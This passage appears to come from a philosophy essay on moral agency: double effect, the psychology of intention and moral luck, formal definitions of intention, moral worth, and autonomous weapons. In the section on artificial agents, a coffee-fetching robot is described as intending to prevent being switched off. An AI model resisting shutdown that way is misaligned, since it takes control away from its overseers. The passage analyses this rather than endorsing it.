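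Fairness is a harder case for the defender. Suppose the program tosses a coin to choose between the two lopsided policies in the table. Each person can then expect 5.5, so someone who cares about the worse-off person's expected total will prefer the coin toss to either policy by itself. The axioms rule out preferring a toss between two options to both of them. Yet it seems reasonable to toss a coin for the sake of fairness, as people do when only one of two children can have the front seat and neither has a better claim.

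The question matters in practice because engineers often infer the reward from people's judgments instead of writing it themselves, as when they train language models on human feedback. Skalse and Abate note that most such methods assume these judgments reflect a scalar, Markovian reward. If the people judging care about fairness between persons, or about thresholds, the method will fit the nearest reward it can find, and collecting more judgments won't remove the error.

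## Intentions: what an agent aims at and what it foresees

Two pilots in the same war each bomb a town and kill the same number of civilians. One, whom philosophers call the strategic bomber, aims at a munitions factory and knows that the people living beside it will die. The other, the terror bomber, aims at the civilians because their deaths will frighten the enemy into surrendering. Even if both raids shorten the war equally, many people would permit the factory raid and forbid the terror raid. A ranking of outcomes can match that judgment only if its author already thinks that the pilots' aims matter.

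### The doctrine of double effect

The best-known defence of the idea that intentions matter is the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who argued that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. A man who defends himself might both save his own life and kill his attacker. Aquinas held that this is lawful if the man aims to save his life and uses no more force than he needs. Later Catholic writers developed the idea into four conditions, all of which an act with a good and a bad effect must meet to be permissible.

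- The act itself is good, or at least morally neutral.
- The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
- The good effect is important enough to justify accepting the bad one.

Both raids can meet the first condition if it is ever acceptable to drop bombs in a just war. Both can meet the fourth, since they kill the same number of people and shorten the war equally. But the terror bomber fails the third condition, because he uses the deaths to bring about the surrender. He fails the second too, because anyone who intends an end also intends the means he has chosen to reach it. A pilot who bombs the factory partly to kill the people next door fails only the second. He intends their deaths, but those deaths don't help put the factory out of action.

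Whether a pilot intends the deaths he causes depends on his plan, not his feelings. A terror bomber may grieve over every death and still have intended it. A strategic bomber may hate the townspeople and be glad that they died, even though he did not fly the raid to kill them.

Judith Jarvis Thomson developed a pair of cases from an example of Philippa Foot's. A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot escape. In the side-track case, a bystander can turn a switch and divert the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. Acting kills one person and saves five in both cases, yet many people would turn the switch and refuse to push the man. This difference can be explained by double effect. The death on the side track is a side effect, since the five would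 be just as safe if that track were empty, but pushing the man saves them only if the trolley hits him, so hitting him is a means of saving them.

Under the doctrine of double effect, the good an agent aims at must be large enough to justify the harm she foresees. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she only foresees the death, because the good effect is far too small. Michael Walzer added that agents must try to reduce the harm they foresee, even at some risk to themselves, so the strategic bomber may have to fly lower to aim better. The doctrine also permits some intended harms, as when a surgeon amputates a leg to save a life.

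### Whether an intention can make an act wrong

Thomson came to reject the doctrine. She imagined a pilot who asks for advice before a raid on a town that has both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. She argued that it would be absurd to tell him that he may go if he intends to destroy the factory but not if he intends to kill the children. His advisers should consider the factory, the hospital and the war. If the raid is wrong, the pilot can't make it permissible by concentrating on the factory as he drops the bomb.

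T. M. Scanlon agrees, and explains why the doctrine seems right. We use moral principles both to decide what to do and to criticise how someone else decided. An intention shows what the agent took to be a reason for acting, so it matters when we criticise their decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of this view, intending a harm doesn't make an otherwise permissible act impermissible, but it can explain what is wrong with the agent's reasoning.

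Scanlon can still condemn terror bombing. He holds that a raid that will kill civilians needs a justification such as destroying a military target, and that frightening people into surrender does not qualify. A raid on a town with no military target is therefore wrong whatever the pilot intends. If the town has a target important enough to justify the raid, a pilot who bombs the town to spread terror acts permissibly, but for a terrible reason, like the gangster who pays for his coffee.

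One reply is that intentions guide what people go on to do. If the townspeople reach their shelters in time, the terror bomber has a reason to return the next day, while the strategic bomber has none once he has destroyed the factory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a similar reading of Aquinas, on which a man who aims at killing will fight more viciously than self-defence requires. A pilot who asks for advice may be choosing between such plans, and his advisers can reasonably object to one of them. But this shows only that a bad intention leads to further acts that are wrong. It doesn't explain why intention would matter for a pilot who has one bomb and no prospect of another raid.

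Warren Quinn restated the doctrine in terms of what happens to the victims. He distinguished harming people by deliberately involving them in something that serves the agent's purpose from harming people whose involvement is of no use to him. The strategic bomber's raid would succeed just as well if the town were empty, whereas the terror bomber needs people in it. Quinn thought that using people in this way requires a stronger justification, though he didn't think it was always wrong. On his account, a terror bomber wrongs the civilians in a special way, even if another pilot could permissibly have dropped the same bomb. Someone who agrees with Scanlon will ask what difference that makes to the civilians, who die either way. Much of the dispute is about whether people have a claim not to be used, beyond their claim not to be killed.

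Both sides can accept that intentions sometimes make acts wrong. If I make you a promise I don't intend to keep, I wrong you by making it, and Scanlon accepts cases of this kind. The shopkeeper who charges a fair price today as the first step in a fraud is another example. The two sides disagree about whether aiming at a harm can make an act wrong when foreseeing the same harm would not. Even if aiming at a harm can't make this difference, a being that could not aim at anything would have no plans for anyone to criticise, so Thomson's argument leaves intentions with a role in moral agency.

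### How finely to describe an intention

The person who pushes the man off the footbridge might say that she never intended his death. She needed only something heavy to stop the trolley, and she would have been delighted if he had survived. Jonathan Bennett made a similar point about the terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. If we accept such narrow descriptions of what an agent intends, double effect forbids almost nothing. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because some harms are so close to the agent's means that it seems absurd to call them side effects.

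Broader descriptions of what an agent intends cause the opposite problem. Catholic teaching has traditionally used the doctrine to permit a doctor to remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, even though the doctor foresees that the fetus will die, while forbidding an abortion to save the mother's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some critics see the death as a side effect in both cases, while others see it as part of the means in both. Several philosophers have proposed ways to distinguish the cases, but none has clearly succeeded.

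Quinn's version avoids some of the difficulty because it doesn't require the harm to be useful. The agent involves the man on the footbridge in stopping the trolley, and he dies as a result, whether or not she needs him to die. But as Shelly Kagan points out, the same is true of a soldier whom somebody shoves onto a grenade. A soldier who throws himself onto it uses his own body in the same way. Defenders of the doctrine have traditionally said that this heroic soldier merely foresees his death. On Quinn's account, they need another explanation of why he may do it, perhaps that he consents.

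There is also evidence that moral opinions affect how people describe intentions. Suppose someone diverts a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. People may be inclined to say that he intended the workman's death, but that someone who diverts it to save five people only foresaw the death. Yet the death plays the same causal part in both cases, since it isn't what saves the flower or the five people. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. If people judge what an agent intended partly by whether they think he acted wrongly, they can't use the intention as independent evidence that he did.

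### Wrongness, blame and punishment

Psychologists have tested how much intentions matter in ordinary moral judgment. Cushman and Young (2011) found that whether harm is a means or a side effect influences people's moral judgments by affecting what they think the agent intended. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes experiments with modified trolley cases, in which people found harm least acceptable when the agent both intended it and used personal force on the victim. The footbridge case differs from the side-track case in both respects.

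Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, separated three things that usually go together: whether an agent believes she will cause harm, whether she wants to, and whether harm occurs. In one of his eight stories, Jenny is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. The story has eight versions, which vary whether she thinks the heat will burn her partner's hand, whether she wants it to, and whether it does. The other stories vary in the same way. Volunteers on a website each read one version of every story, and a separate group of 160 people answered each question, about wrongness, permissibility, blame or punishment. The table shows what share of the variation in their average answers each factor explained.

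| Judgment | Belief | Desire | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Whether Jenny's partner got burned hardly affected how wrong people thought her behaviour was, but it substantially affected how much they blamed her and how severely they would punish her. Belief also mattered much more than desire in judgments of wrongness, blame and permissibility. Cushman finds this natural, because serving a guest a cake you believe is poisoned is wrong even if you don't want to hurt anyone.

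This result is consistent with double effect, although it may seem to show that foreseeing a harm is what matters. Jenny has no good end that could justify a burned hand, so her act fails the fourth condition even if she only foresees the burn. A fair test needs a harm that might be worth accepting, as in the trolley cases.

### Moral luck

Cushman begins with two friends, Hal and Peter, who get drunk together and drive home on icy roads. Each loses control of his car. Hal hits a tree, and Peter kills a girl playing in the snow. By Cushman's account of Massachusetts law, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter two and a half to fifteen years in prison. Their conduct was the same, and the girl was in Peter's path only by chance. Philosophers call this moral luck. Such cases are perhaps the strongest everyday evidence that outcomes count, because few people would fine Peter $250 or imprison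 Hal for years.

Cushman's results suggest that people judge Peter's and Hal's acts about equally wrong but hold Peter responsible for something Hal didn't do.

Another of Cushman's experiments is evidence that people don't assign blame just by counting bad results. This time the partner always burned her hand. In half of the versions Jenny caused the burn, and in the rest her partner let go in time but then picked up a different piece of hot metal. Whether Jenny was the cause explained 56% of the variation in blame, and her belief explained only 25%. When Jenny tried and failed to burn her partner, people blamed her less if the partner then got burned by accident than if nobody got hurt, even though the accident made the outcome worse. Cushman explains this as a competition between two mental processes. One identifies who caused a harm, and the other assesses the agent's state of mind. When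 a harm has another cause, the first process reduces blame for Jenny by partly overriding the second. Critics suggested that people had interpreted the question in an unintended way, but Cushman later reported results that count against that explanation.

People may also reject moral luck when they think about it. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, had the same people judge a lucky and an unlucky agent side by side. The great majority considered the two equally blameworthy and their acts equally wrong, although punishment still depended more on the outcome. When separate groups each read about one agent, the outcome affected all four kinds of judgment measured. Much of this effect came from hindsight, because people who knew that harm had occurred thought it had been more likely from the start and the agent more negligent. Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, calls the general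 pattern a "backwards inference" from an outcome to the agent's mind.

So outcomes play a smaller role in moral luck than the drivers' sentences suggest. Hindsight explains part of the difference in blame, and there are practical reasons for part of the difference in punishment, since courts can establish a death more easily than they can measure recklessness. Peter also has an obligation to the girl's parents, and Hal has no such obligation to anyone. All of this can be true even if Peter was no worse a driver or a man than Hal.

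### Intentions across cultures

Most of the people in such experiments live in large industrial societies. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues tested the same kind of judgment in eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and small farmers, and in two Western communities (*Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, 2016). Participants judged stories about physical harm, poisoning, theft and breaking food taboos. People in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine gave intentions considerable weight. In the small-scale societies the weight varied greatly, and in some cases intentions made no difference.

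People who give intentions little weight in some judgments may still have the idea of an innocent mistake. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) reports that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe even when the couple didn't know they were related, and that the whole community must then repair the damage. But the same people understand how intention bears on blame, even in cases of incest. Astuti and Bloch conclude that people are considering both who is to blame and what would become of society if such things happened. If the same is true elsewhere, a judgment that ignores intention may be about the effect on society rather than about blame. Barrett's findings still count against any claim that all human morality gives intentions the weight they have in Los Angeles.

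Western participants may not treat every offence alike either. *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains* describes an influential finding by Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe that innocent intentions seemed to excuse harm more than impurity. For example, people judged accidentally poisoning a cousin who has an undisclosed peanut allergy less wrong than accidentally sleeping with a long-lost sibling. In a later test, however, Kupfer found that intention had a large effect, which was no smaller for disgusting acts than for harmful ones. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) considers whether the original difference came from the choice of stories, since the impure acts may also have been more serious or weirder than the harmful ones.

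### A formal definition of intention

The argument about double effect repeatedly raised the question of whether the agent would still have had a reason to act if the effect had been settled anyway. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) turns this question into a definition of intention. It uses causal models like the earlier one of the gas grill, and adds the agent's beliefs, as probabilities, and preferences, as a utility (a number for how good the agent considers each outcome).

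Let *a* be the act that the agent performed, *a′* an alternative, and O a set of effects. We suppose that the agent does *a′* instead, but we intervene to give each effect in O the value it would have had under *a*. The agent intends to affect everything in O if two conditions hold.

- Expected utility of *a* ≤ expected utility of *a′* with O fixed in this way, for at least one alternative.
- No smaller set of effects, taken from O, passes the same test.

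This means that once the effects in O are guaranteed, the agent has no further motive for *a*. The definition uses a set because an agent may have several aims. If Louis plants a bomb because he wants two people dead, he would still plant it if one of them were about to die of a heart attack. Only guaranteeing both deaths removes his reason, so he intends both. Without the rule about smaller sets, we could add any side effect to the list of things the agent intended.

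To apply this to the trolley cases, suppose that each death has a utility of −10 and that turning the switch or pushing the man has a utility of −1. Acting then gives a total of −10 − 1 = −11 in both cases, while doing nothing gives −50. The table shows the utility of doing nothing if we fixed one effect in advance.

| Case | Effect fixed in advance | Result of doing nothing | Utility | At least −11? |
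|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side track | The five survive | Nobody dies | 0 | yes |
| Side track | The one dies | Six die | −60 | no |
| Footbridge | The trolley hits the man | One dies | −10 | yes |
| Footbridge | The man dies | Six die | −60 | no |

On the side track, the agent intends to save the five but doesn't intend the death of the one, because fixing the survival of the five is enough to remove her reason to act, without also fixing the death. On the footbridge, the agent intends the trolley to hit the man. This matches the doctrine of double effect, except that the definition doesn't count his death as intended.

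The closeness problem also arises in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's treatment of the loop case, where the side track curves back towards the five and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. The footbridge case has the same structure. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the agent intends only the collision. If a single variable covers both, fixing the man's death in the model also stops the trolley, so the agent intends the death. They suggest using the single variable for an agent who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

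On this view, how specific an intention is depends on how the agent sees the situation. That is plausible as psychology but awkward for the doctrine of double effect, because an agent who could imagine the man surviving would be guilty of less than one who could not.

What an agent intends also depends on which alternatives we compare with his act. Someone can save George, save Tom and Jim but dirty his new shoes, or do nothing, and he saves George. If we compare this with doing nothing, he intends only to save George. If we also compare it with saving Tom and Jim, he intends to keep his shoes clean as well. For this reason, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow the comparison to include the morally preferable act. Moral expectations can therefore affect what an agent counts as intending, which may partly explain how Knobe's participants responded.

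### Intentions in artificial agents

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, adapt this definition to machines and correct a fault in it. Their example is a program that recommends videos and gets a reward when the user keeps watching. It gets a larger reward if the user falls asleep with the app running, but it can't make this happen. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent intends the best outcome it considers possible among those it wants to affect, so the program intends the user to fall asleep and doesn't intend him to watch while awake. Ward and colleagues instead hold an effect fixed only in circumstances where the program's choice changes it. They prove that an agent can then intend only what its decision causes, according to its own model of the world.

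Their definition includes means as well as ends. A robot that must fetch coffee intends to get the beans and work the machine. If somebody is likely to switch it off first, it also intends to prevent that. Each of these counts as intended because the robot could skip the step if its result were guaranteed. Foreseen side effects don't count, although lawyers sometimes use a broader notion, indirect intent, that includes nearly certain ones. Under indirect intent, a man who blows up a plane for the insurance money intends to kill the passengers, and the strategic bomber intends to kill the civilians.

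Because a machine's beliefs and desires are hard to determine, Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural definition. Roughly, a system intends an effect if it changes its behaviour when we guarantee that effect. They prove that the two definitions agree for a system that always adapts optimally to changes in its surroundings and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. Researchers had trained one program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the character, the character carried on to the end of the level, so by this test the program had not intended to get the coin. A program trained on levels with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once the coin was within reach. In ordinary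 play, where the coin is at the far end, both programs get it, so their behavior there doesn't reveal this difference.

Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. They told the model that its goal was to make the user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued if the user mentioned an apple. In another conversation, a user who feared he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, and GPT-4 urged him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to take the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended to get him help.

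The method gave a stranger result when GPT-4 was asked to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. It translated them, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Since guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed the behaviour, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. But the model may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, or naming it may have made harmlessness weigh more heavily against helpfulness. The same doubt applies to the heart attack example, where the extra sentence guarantees that help is coming but also changes what is useful to say next. These were a few demonstrations, not a systematic trial, and a language model may respond to the wording of a guarantee rather than its content.

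### Behaviour that fits an intention, and plans

A thermostat intends to keep the room warm under Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition, because it stops running the heater if the sun keeps the room warm. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and they think it suits systems better the more closely those systems resemble rational agents.

Many philosophers mean more by an intention. In an influential account, Michael Bratman describes intentions as parts of plans. Someone who intends to fly to Rome on Friday looks for a ticket, turns down invitations for Friday evening and doesn't keep reconsidering whether to go. The plan exists before the behaviour and guides it, even if she misses the flight.

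The pricing program charges locals fairly so that they come back. Suppose every local were certain to make three visits whatever the price. The finished program would still charge 2 a visit, because it doesn't check whether customers would return anyway. If the engineers retrained it under this guarantee, it would learn to charge 5, since three visits would then bring in 15 instead of 6. The behavioural definition considers only which policy goes with which change, so whether the program intends the locals to return depends on whether we test it alone or together with its training.

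Later work has looked for better evidence of both kinds. In 2024 Matt MacDermott, one of Ward's co-authors, and other researchers proposed a measure of how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal, so a system can fit a goal to a greater or lesser degree. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined the inside of a model as it wrote rhyming verse. They found that it had often selected possible rhyme words before it began a line, and when they suppressed the word it would have ended on, it wrote a different line with another rhyme. This is evidence of a small plan, because changing the aim directly also changed the steps towards it.

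## Reasons: doing right because it is right

Two people each hide a fugitive from a mob, with no aim beyond keeping him safe. One does it because the mob would kill the fugitive. The other does it because he and the fugitive belong to the same church, and he would have handed over anyone from outside it. They have the same aim but different reasons, and most people would give them different amounts of credit.

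Kant called this credit moral worth. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, also speaks of negative moral worth, which is blame. Both depend partly on how right or wrong the act is. Even philosophers who agree that motives don't make an act right disagree about which motives earn credit for it.

### Acting from duty

Kant held that an act has moral worth only when the agent does it "without any inclination, simply from duty" (quoted in *Huckleberry Finn and the Motive of Duty Thesis*, 2026). His shopkeeper fails this test, and so do people who help others because they enjoy making them happy. Kant thought that such help deserves praise and encouragement but has no true moral worth. If grief deadened such a person's sympathy and he still helped others because he ought to, his act would have moral worth for the first time.

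Kant ranked the grudging helper above the warm one because he worried that sympathy leads people to do right only by luck. Many readers find this ranking perverse. Barbara Herman, who defends Kant, imagines someone who sees a man struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum. A person moved only by sympathy helps him, and so helps a thief steal a painting. Someone who also cares whether helping is right would stop to wonder what was going on.

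A sense of duty can go wrong in the same way. The man who protects only members of his church may sincerely regard this as his duty. When he protects a fugitive who belongs to it, he does the right thing from duty as he understands it, though he would have let a fugitive of another faith die. Kantians can answer that the motive they admire is respect for a law that covers everyone, and that sectarian loyalty isn't that motive even if he calls it "duty". This is a fair answer, but Kantians who give it concede that wanting to do right is not enough, and that the agent also needs roughly the right idea of what that involves.

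Other critics think duty is the wrong thing to have in mind. Bernard Williams discussed a man who can rescue only one of several people, one of whom is his wife. If he saves her because she is his wife and because it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, he has, in Williams's phrase, "one thought too many". Michael Smith similarly argued that good people care directly about honesty and the welfare of their friends and children. He thought someone who cared about these things only because they were right would be making a fetish of morality.

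### Responding to what makes the act right

Another account of moral worth doesn't require the agent to think about duty. *From duty for the right reasons* calls it the Right Reasons View and associates it with Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits. In *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue*, Harman (2007) summarises Arpaly's version as the claim that an agent earns praise by responding to the features that in fact make her action right, whether or not she thinks of them as moral. Suppose hiding a fugitive is right because a mob would otherwise kill him. On this view, a man who hides him for that reason deserves credit, but a man who hides him for the sake of his church does not, however dutiful he feels.

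Markovits gives the example of a fanatical dog-lover who risks his life to rescue strangers. He would have abandoned them if his dog had needed rescuing at the same time. But his dog was safe, and he acted because the strangers were in danger, so he seems to deserve full credit for saving them.

For Markovits, the problem with Kant's shopkeeper is his present reasons, and the fact that he would overcharge tourists is only evidence about them. Arpaly, however, thinks credit varies with how much the agent cares. Someone who would have helped even if she were depressed, or if helping required great sacrifice, shows more concern and deserves more praise than someone who helps only when it is easy.

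### Huckleberry Finn

Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is a boy from a slave-owning town who travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Like everyone he knows, Huck regards helping a runaway as a kind of theft. He feels guilty towards Miss Watson, Jim's owner, and sets off in a canoe to report Jim. But when he meets two armed men looking for runaways, he can't go through with it. He tells them that the man on his raft is white and lets them conclude that there is smallpox on board, so they keep away. Later he writes a letter telling Miss Watson where Jim is, but then he remembers how good Jim has been to him and tears it up, expecting to go to hell for it.

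Jonathan Bennett, who introduced the case into modern moral philosophy, described it as a conflict between Huck's sympathy and a bad morality. Arpaly thinks Huck's sympathy tracks the reason it would be wrong to hand Jim over, which is that Jim is a person. After their time on the raft, Huck responds to him as a friend and a person like himself. *Unprincipled Virtue*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that on this view Huck responds to the right sorts of reasons despite his conscious beliefs. If he had lied only because the men frightened him, he would have done the right thing by luck, and Arpaly would give him no credit.

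James Montmarquet argues that Huck's act isn't praiseworthy because Huck doesn't believe that he should help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends Huck against this argument. *Huckleberry Finn and the Motive of Duty Thesis* instead argues that Huck acts from an implicit commitment to Kant's principle of humanity, which requires us to treat people as ends and never merely as means. This preserves Kant's condition, but it implies that a boy can act from duty while feeling certain that he is violating it.

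The novel also contains some evidence against a generous reading of Huck. When Tom Sawyer offers to help free Jim, Huck is astonished and thinks less of Tom for it. Huck doesn't seem to have learned much about slavery from his response to Jim.

### Knowing that the act is right

Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, argues that an act has moral worth if and only if its rightness motivates the agent. For this, the agent must care about doing what is right and know that her act is right. Huck doesn't know that his act is right, since nobody can know something he firmly believes to be false. Someone who accepts Sliwa's condition can still admire Huck's kindness and think him a better boy than most in his town, while denying him credit for doing the right thing.

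Zoë Johnson King reaches a similar verdict by asking what it takes to do right on purpose. In her view, an agent deserves credit for doing the right thing only if she is trying to do the right thing and her success is no accident. Suppose a woman buys raffle ticket 57 because she is 57 years old, and it wins. It is the winning ticket because its number is 57, and she chose it because of that number, yet she hasn't deliberately bought the winning ticket. If the analogy holds, Huck deliberately protects his friend, which happens to be right, but he doesn't deliberately do the right thing.

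A defender of Huck can reply that a raffle number matters only for winning, whereas Jim's freedom matters whether or not anyone classifies protecting it as right. The two sides disagree about whether rightness is itself worth caring about or is only a label for the other things that are. The table compares how the accounts apply to Huck and to the man who does right by luck because the fugitive belongs to his church.

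| What earns credit | Huck | The man who protects only his church |
|---|---|---|
| Acting from duty, as the agent understands it | no | yes |
| Responding to what makes the act right (Arpaly, Markovits) | yes | no |
| Caring about what is right and knowing that the act is right (Sliwa) | no | no |
| Trying to do right and succeeding by more than luck (Johnson King) | no | no |

Sliwa can deny credit to the second man because his true belief is based on a false principle and so isn't knowledge. All four accounts deny credit to Kant's shopkeeper.

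### Taking advice

Alison Hills thinks that credit depends on where a person's knowledge comes from. If credit simply required knowledge, the source shouldn't matter. In her example, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor believes her and gives it up.

If the friend is right, Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but Hills argues that she doesn't understand why. Hills describes moral understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who has it can follow an explanation of why an act is wrong, give one in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons herself, and do the same in similar cases. Eleanor can't work out from the reasons about meat whether eating eggs is also wrong, so she will have to ask her friend again.

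People don't usually object to taking someone's word for things, such as trusting station staff about the time of a train. Hills thinks moral questions are different because we should act for the reasons that make an act right, as well as get the answer right. Eleanor gives up meat because her friend said eating it is wrong, but her friend's saying so isn't what makes it wrong.

Eleanor does better on Sliwa's condition, because she cares about doing right and knows that she is doing it. Some deference even looks like a moral achievement. A teacher who knows that she marks her favourites too generously may ask a colleague to decide a borderline grade. She is responding to a good reason, her own bias, and she understands it, whereas Eleanor could ask her friend about everything without understanding any reasons. So it seems possible to defer for the right reasons sometimes, but someone who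 always deferred would be relying on her friend's moral competence rather than her own.

### How responsive an agent must be

The accounts so far are about credit for particular acts. Philosophers often explain why we can hold even Kant's shopkeeper responsible by appealing to his reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) gives the most detailed account. They ask whether the process that produced an act responds to reasons, rather than whether the whole person does, partly to deal with Harry Frankfurt's cases, in which someone is ready to make the agent act a certain way but never needs to.

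Fischer and Ravizza separate receptivity, which is recognising reasons, from reactivity, which is choosing and acting on them. Suppose a woman goes to a football match although she knows she ought to stay at home and finish an urgent report. It would be too strict to hold people responsible only if they act on every sufficient reason they have, because then neither she nor anyone else who gives in to temptation would be responsible for doing so.

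A very weak standard would require only that she would do otherwise in at least one possible situation where she had sufficient reason to. Suppose she would stay at home if the ticket cost $1,000 but would see no objection to paying $2,000. She would meet the standard even though her grasp of reasons is badly flawed.

Fischer and Ravizza therefore require more receptivity than reactivity. The agent must recognise reasons in a regular pattern that others can understand, and some of those reasons must be moral. But she only has to react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise, in some possible situation. They argue that this is enough because a process that can react to one such reason can react to any of them. For example, if the price of the ticket could have kept the woman at home, the report could have kept her at home too.

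Alfred Mele gives an example that casts doubt on this last step. An agoraphobic man hasn't left his house for years and wouldn't leave it even for his daughter's wedding, though he would run out if the house caught fire. He can react to one reason, but it seems harsh to hold him responsible for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza could say that the fire would set off a different process from the one that keeps him indoors. But they would then need a general rule for when two processes count as the same, and they don't offer one.

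The requirement about moral reasons excludes someone who follows his own interests intelligently but can't see another person's pain as a reason for anything. Philosophers often use psychopaths as the example, though it is unclear whether psychopaths fail to recognise moral reasons or recognise them and don't care. The requirement also excludes the bread-pricing program, which responds in a regular way to whether a customer is a local or a tourist but not to whether the customer would lose money unfairly. Engineers could add such a response. But Fischer and Ravizza also require the agent to take responsibility for the process, by coming to see herself as the source of her actions and as a fair target for praise and blame. The program doesn't meet this requirement because it has no view of itself.

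### Right acts and fitting responses

Work on artificial agents also distinguishes right acts from creditable ones, but in different terms. Knoks and Slavkovik separate categories such as right and wrong, which apply to acts, from fittingness, which applies primarily to an agent's responses to a situation. A response is fitting if the agent gets things right. In their example, a donor who is moved by the colour of doctors' eyes makes the right donation, but it isn't a fitting response.

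The distinction between doing what is right and doing it for the right reason is harder to apply to a system that learns from rewards. Knoks and Slavkovik suggest that an action is right if it belongs to the best policy, and that choosing it is a fitting response because it belongs to that policy. A system that makes the right choice then automatically makes a fitting one. This standard covers only which action the system chooses in each state, so it can't distinguish a donor who gives for the wrong reason from one who gives for the right reason. Restoring the distinction would require asking what the choice depends on.

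They also doubt that rewards can serve as reasons. If you break a promise to meet a friend for dinner because you have to save a drowning child, the child's danger outweighs the promise, but the promise still counts, which is why you owe your friend an apology. Reasons come in kinds, such as promises and harms, whereas a reward is a single number. If saving the child scores 100 and breaking the promise scores −3, the system receives 97, and that total doesn't show that anyone is owed an apology.

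Knoks and Slavkovik therefore favour systems that can justify a decision by the particular considerations for and against it. A system trained in the standard way can justify its choice only by saying that it maximised the reward. We often accept as little detail from people. Someone who serves us a vegan lunch may say only "I thought it was the right thing to do", but Knoks and Slavkovik think we would be more reluctant to accept that answer from a machine.

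### Machines that kill without reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, use these ideas to object to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. They first argue that no list of rules can capture moral judgment, so a machine that follows rules will make moral mistakes. They then argue that autonomous weapons would be objectionable even if a machine could decide as well as the best human soldier.

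- Anyone who makes decisions about life and death ought to make them for the right reasons.
- Machines cannot act for the right reasons, because they do not act for reasons at all.
- There is therefore a moral objection to letting machines make such decisions, even if they always choose correctly.

To support the first premise, Purves and colleagues describe a soldier who fights in a just war and obeys its rules, but who kills because he hates the enemy's race. Most people would be reluctant to send him. A second soldier hates nobody, but he does not treat the suffering he causes as a reason to hold back. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) quotes their description of this soldier, who joins up perhaps because he loves following orders, and who spares civilians, though not for moral reasons. Purves and colleagues think that deploying an autonomous weapon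 is like deploying the second soldier.

The second premise depends on what it takes to act for a reason. Purves and colleagues consider several theories of this. Depending on the theory, the agent needs a belief and a desire, a belief-like attitude about what counts as a reason, or a sense that some consideration stands out. They argue that machines have none of these. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, concedes to a referee that machines do have reasons for their decisions, though not human ones. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots would have to tell combatants from non-combatants, and that their makers should also want them to interpret human expressions of blame and respond properly. Such a robot would be responsive to reasons to some degree. Whether it would also need a mind is a separate dispute.

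### Fewer deaths or better motives

If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, it would be strange to tell a family that they must face the soldiers anyway because the soldiers have better motives. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* argues, following the roboticist Ronald Arkin, that a machine only needs to perform better than the average human soldier. It cites a US Army survey from the Iraq War and says that troops admitted or observed a staggering number of war crimes.

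Purves and colleagues can accept much of this. They claim only that the lack of right reasons counts against autonomous weapons, and they allow that a large enough moral advantage could outweigh it. They even accept the odd consequence that their objection applies to a landmine sophisticated enough to spare civilians but not to an ordinary one, because only the sophisticated mine would choose whom to kill, and it would do so without the right reasons. They still think the sophisticated mine could be a moral improvement. Their argument would then decide whether to use autonomous weapons only when machines and soldiers did about equally well.

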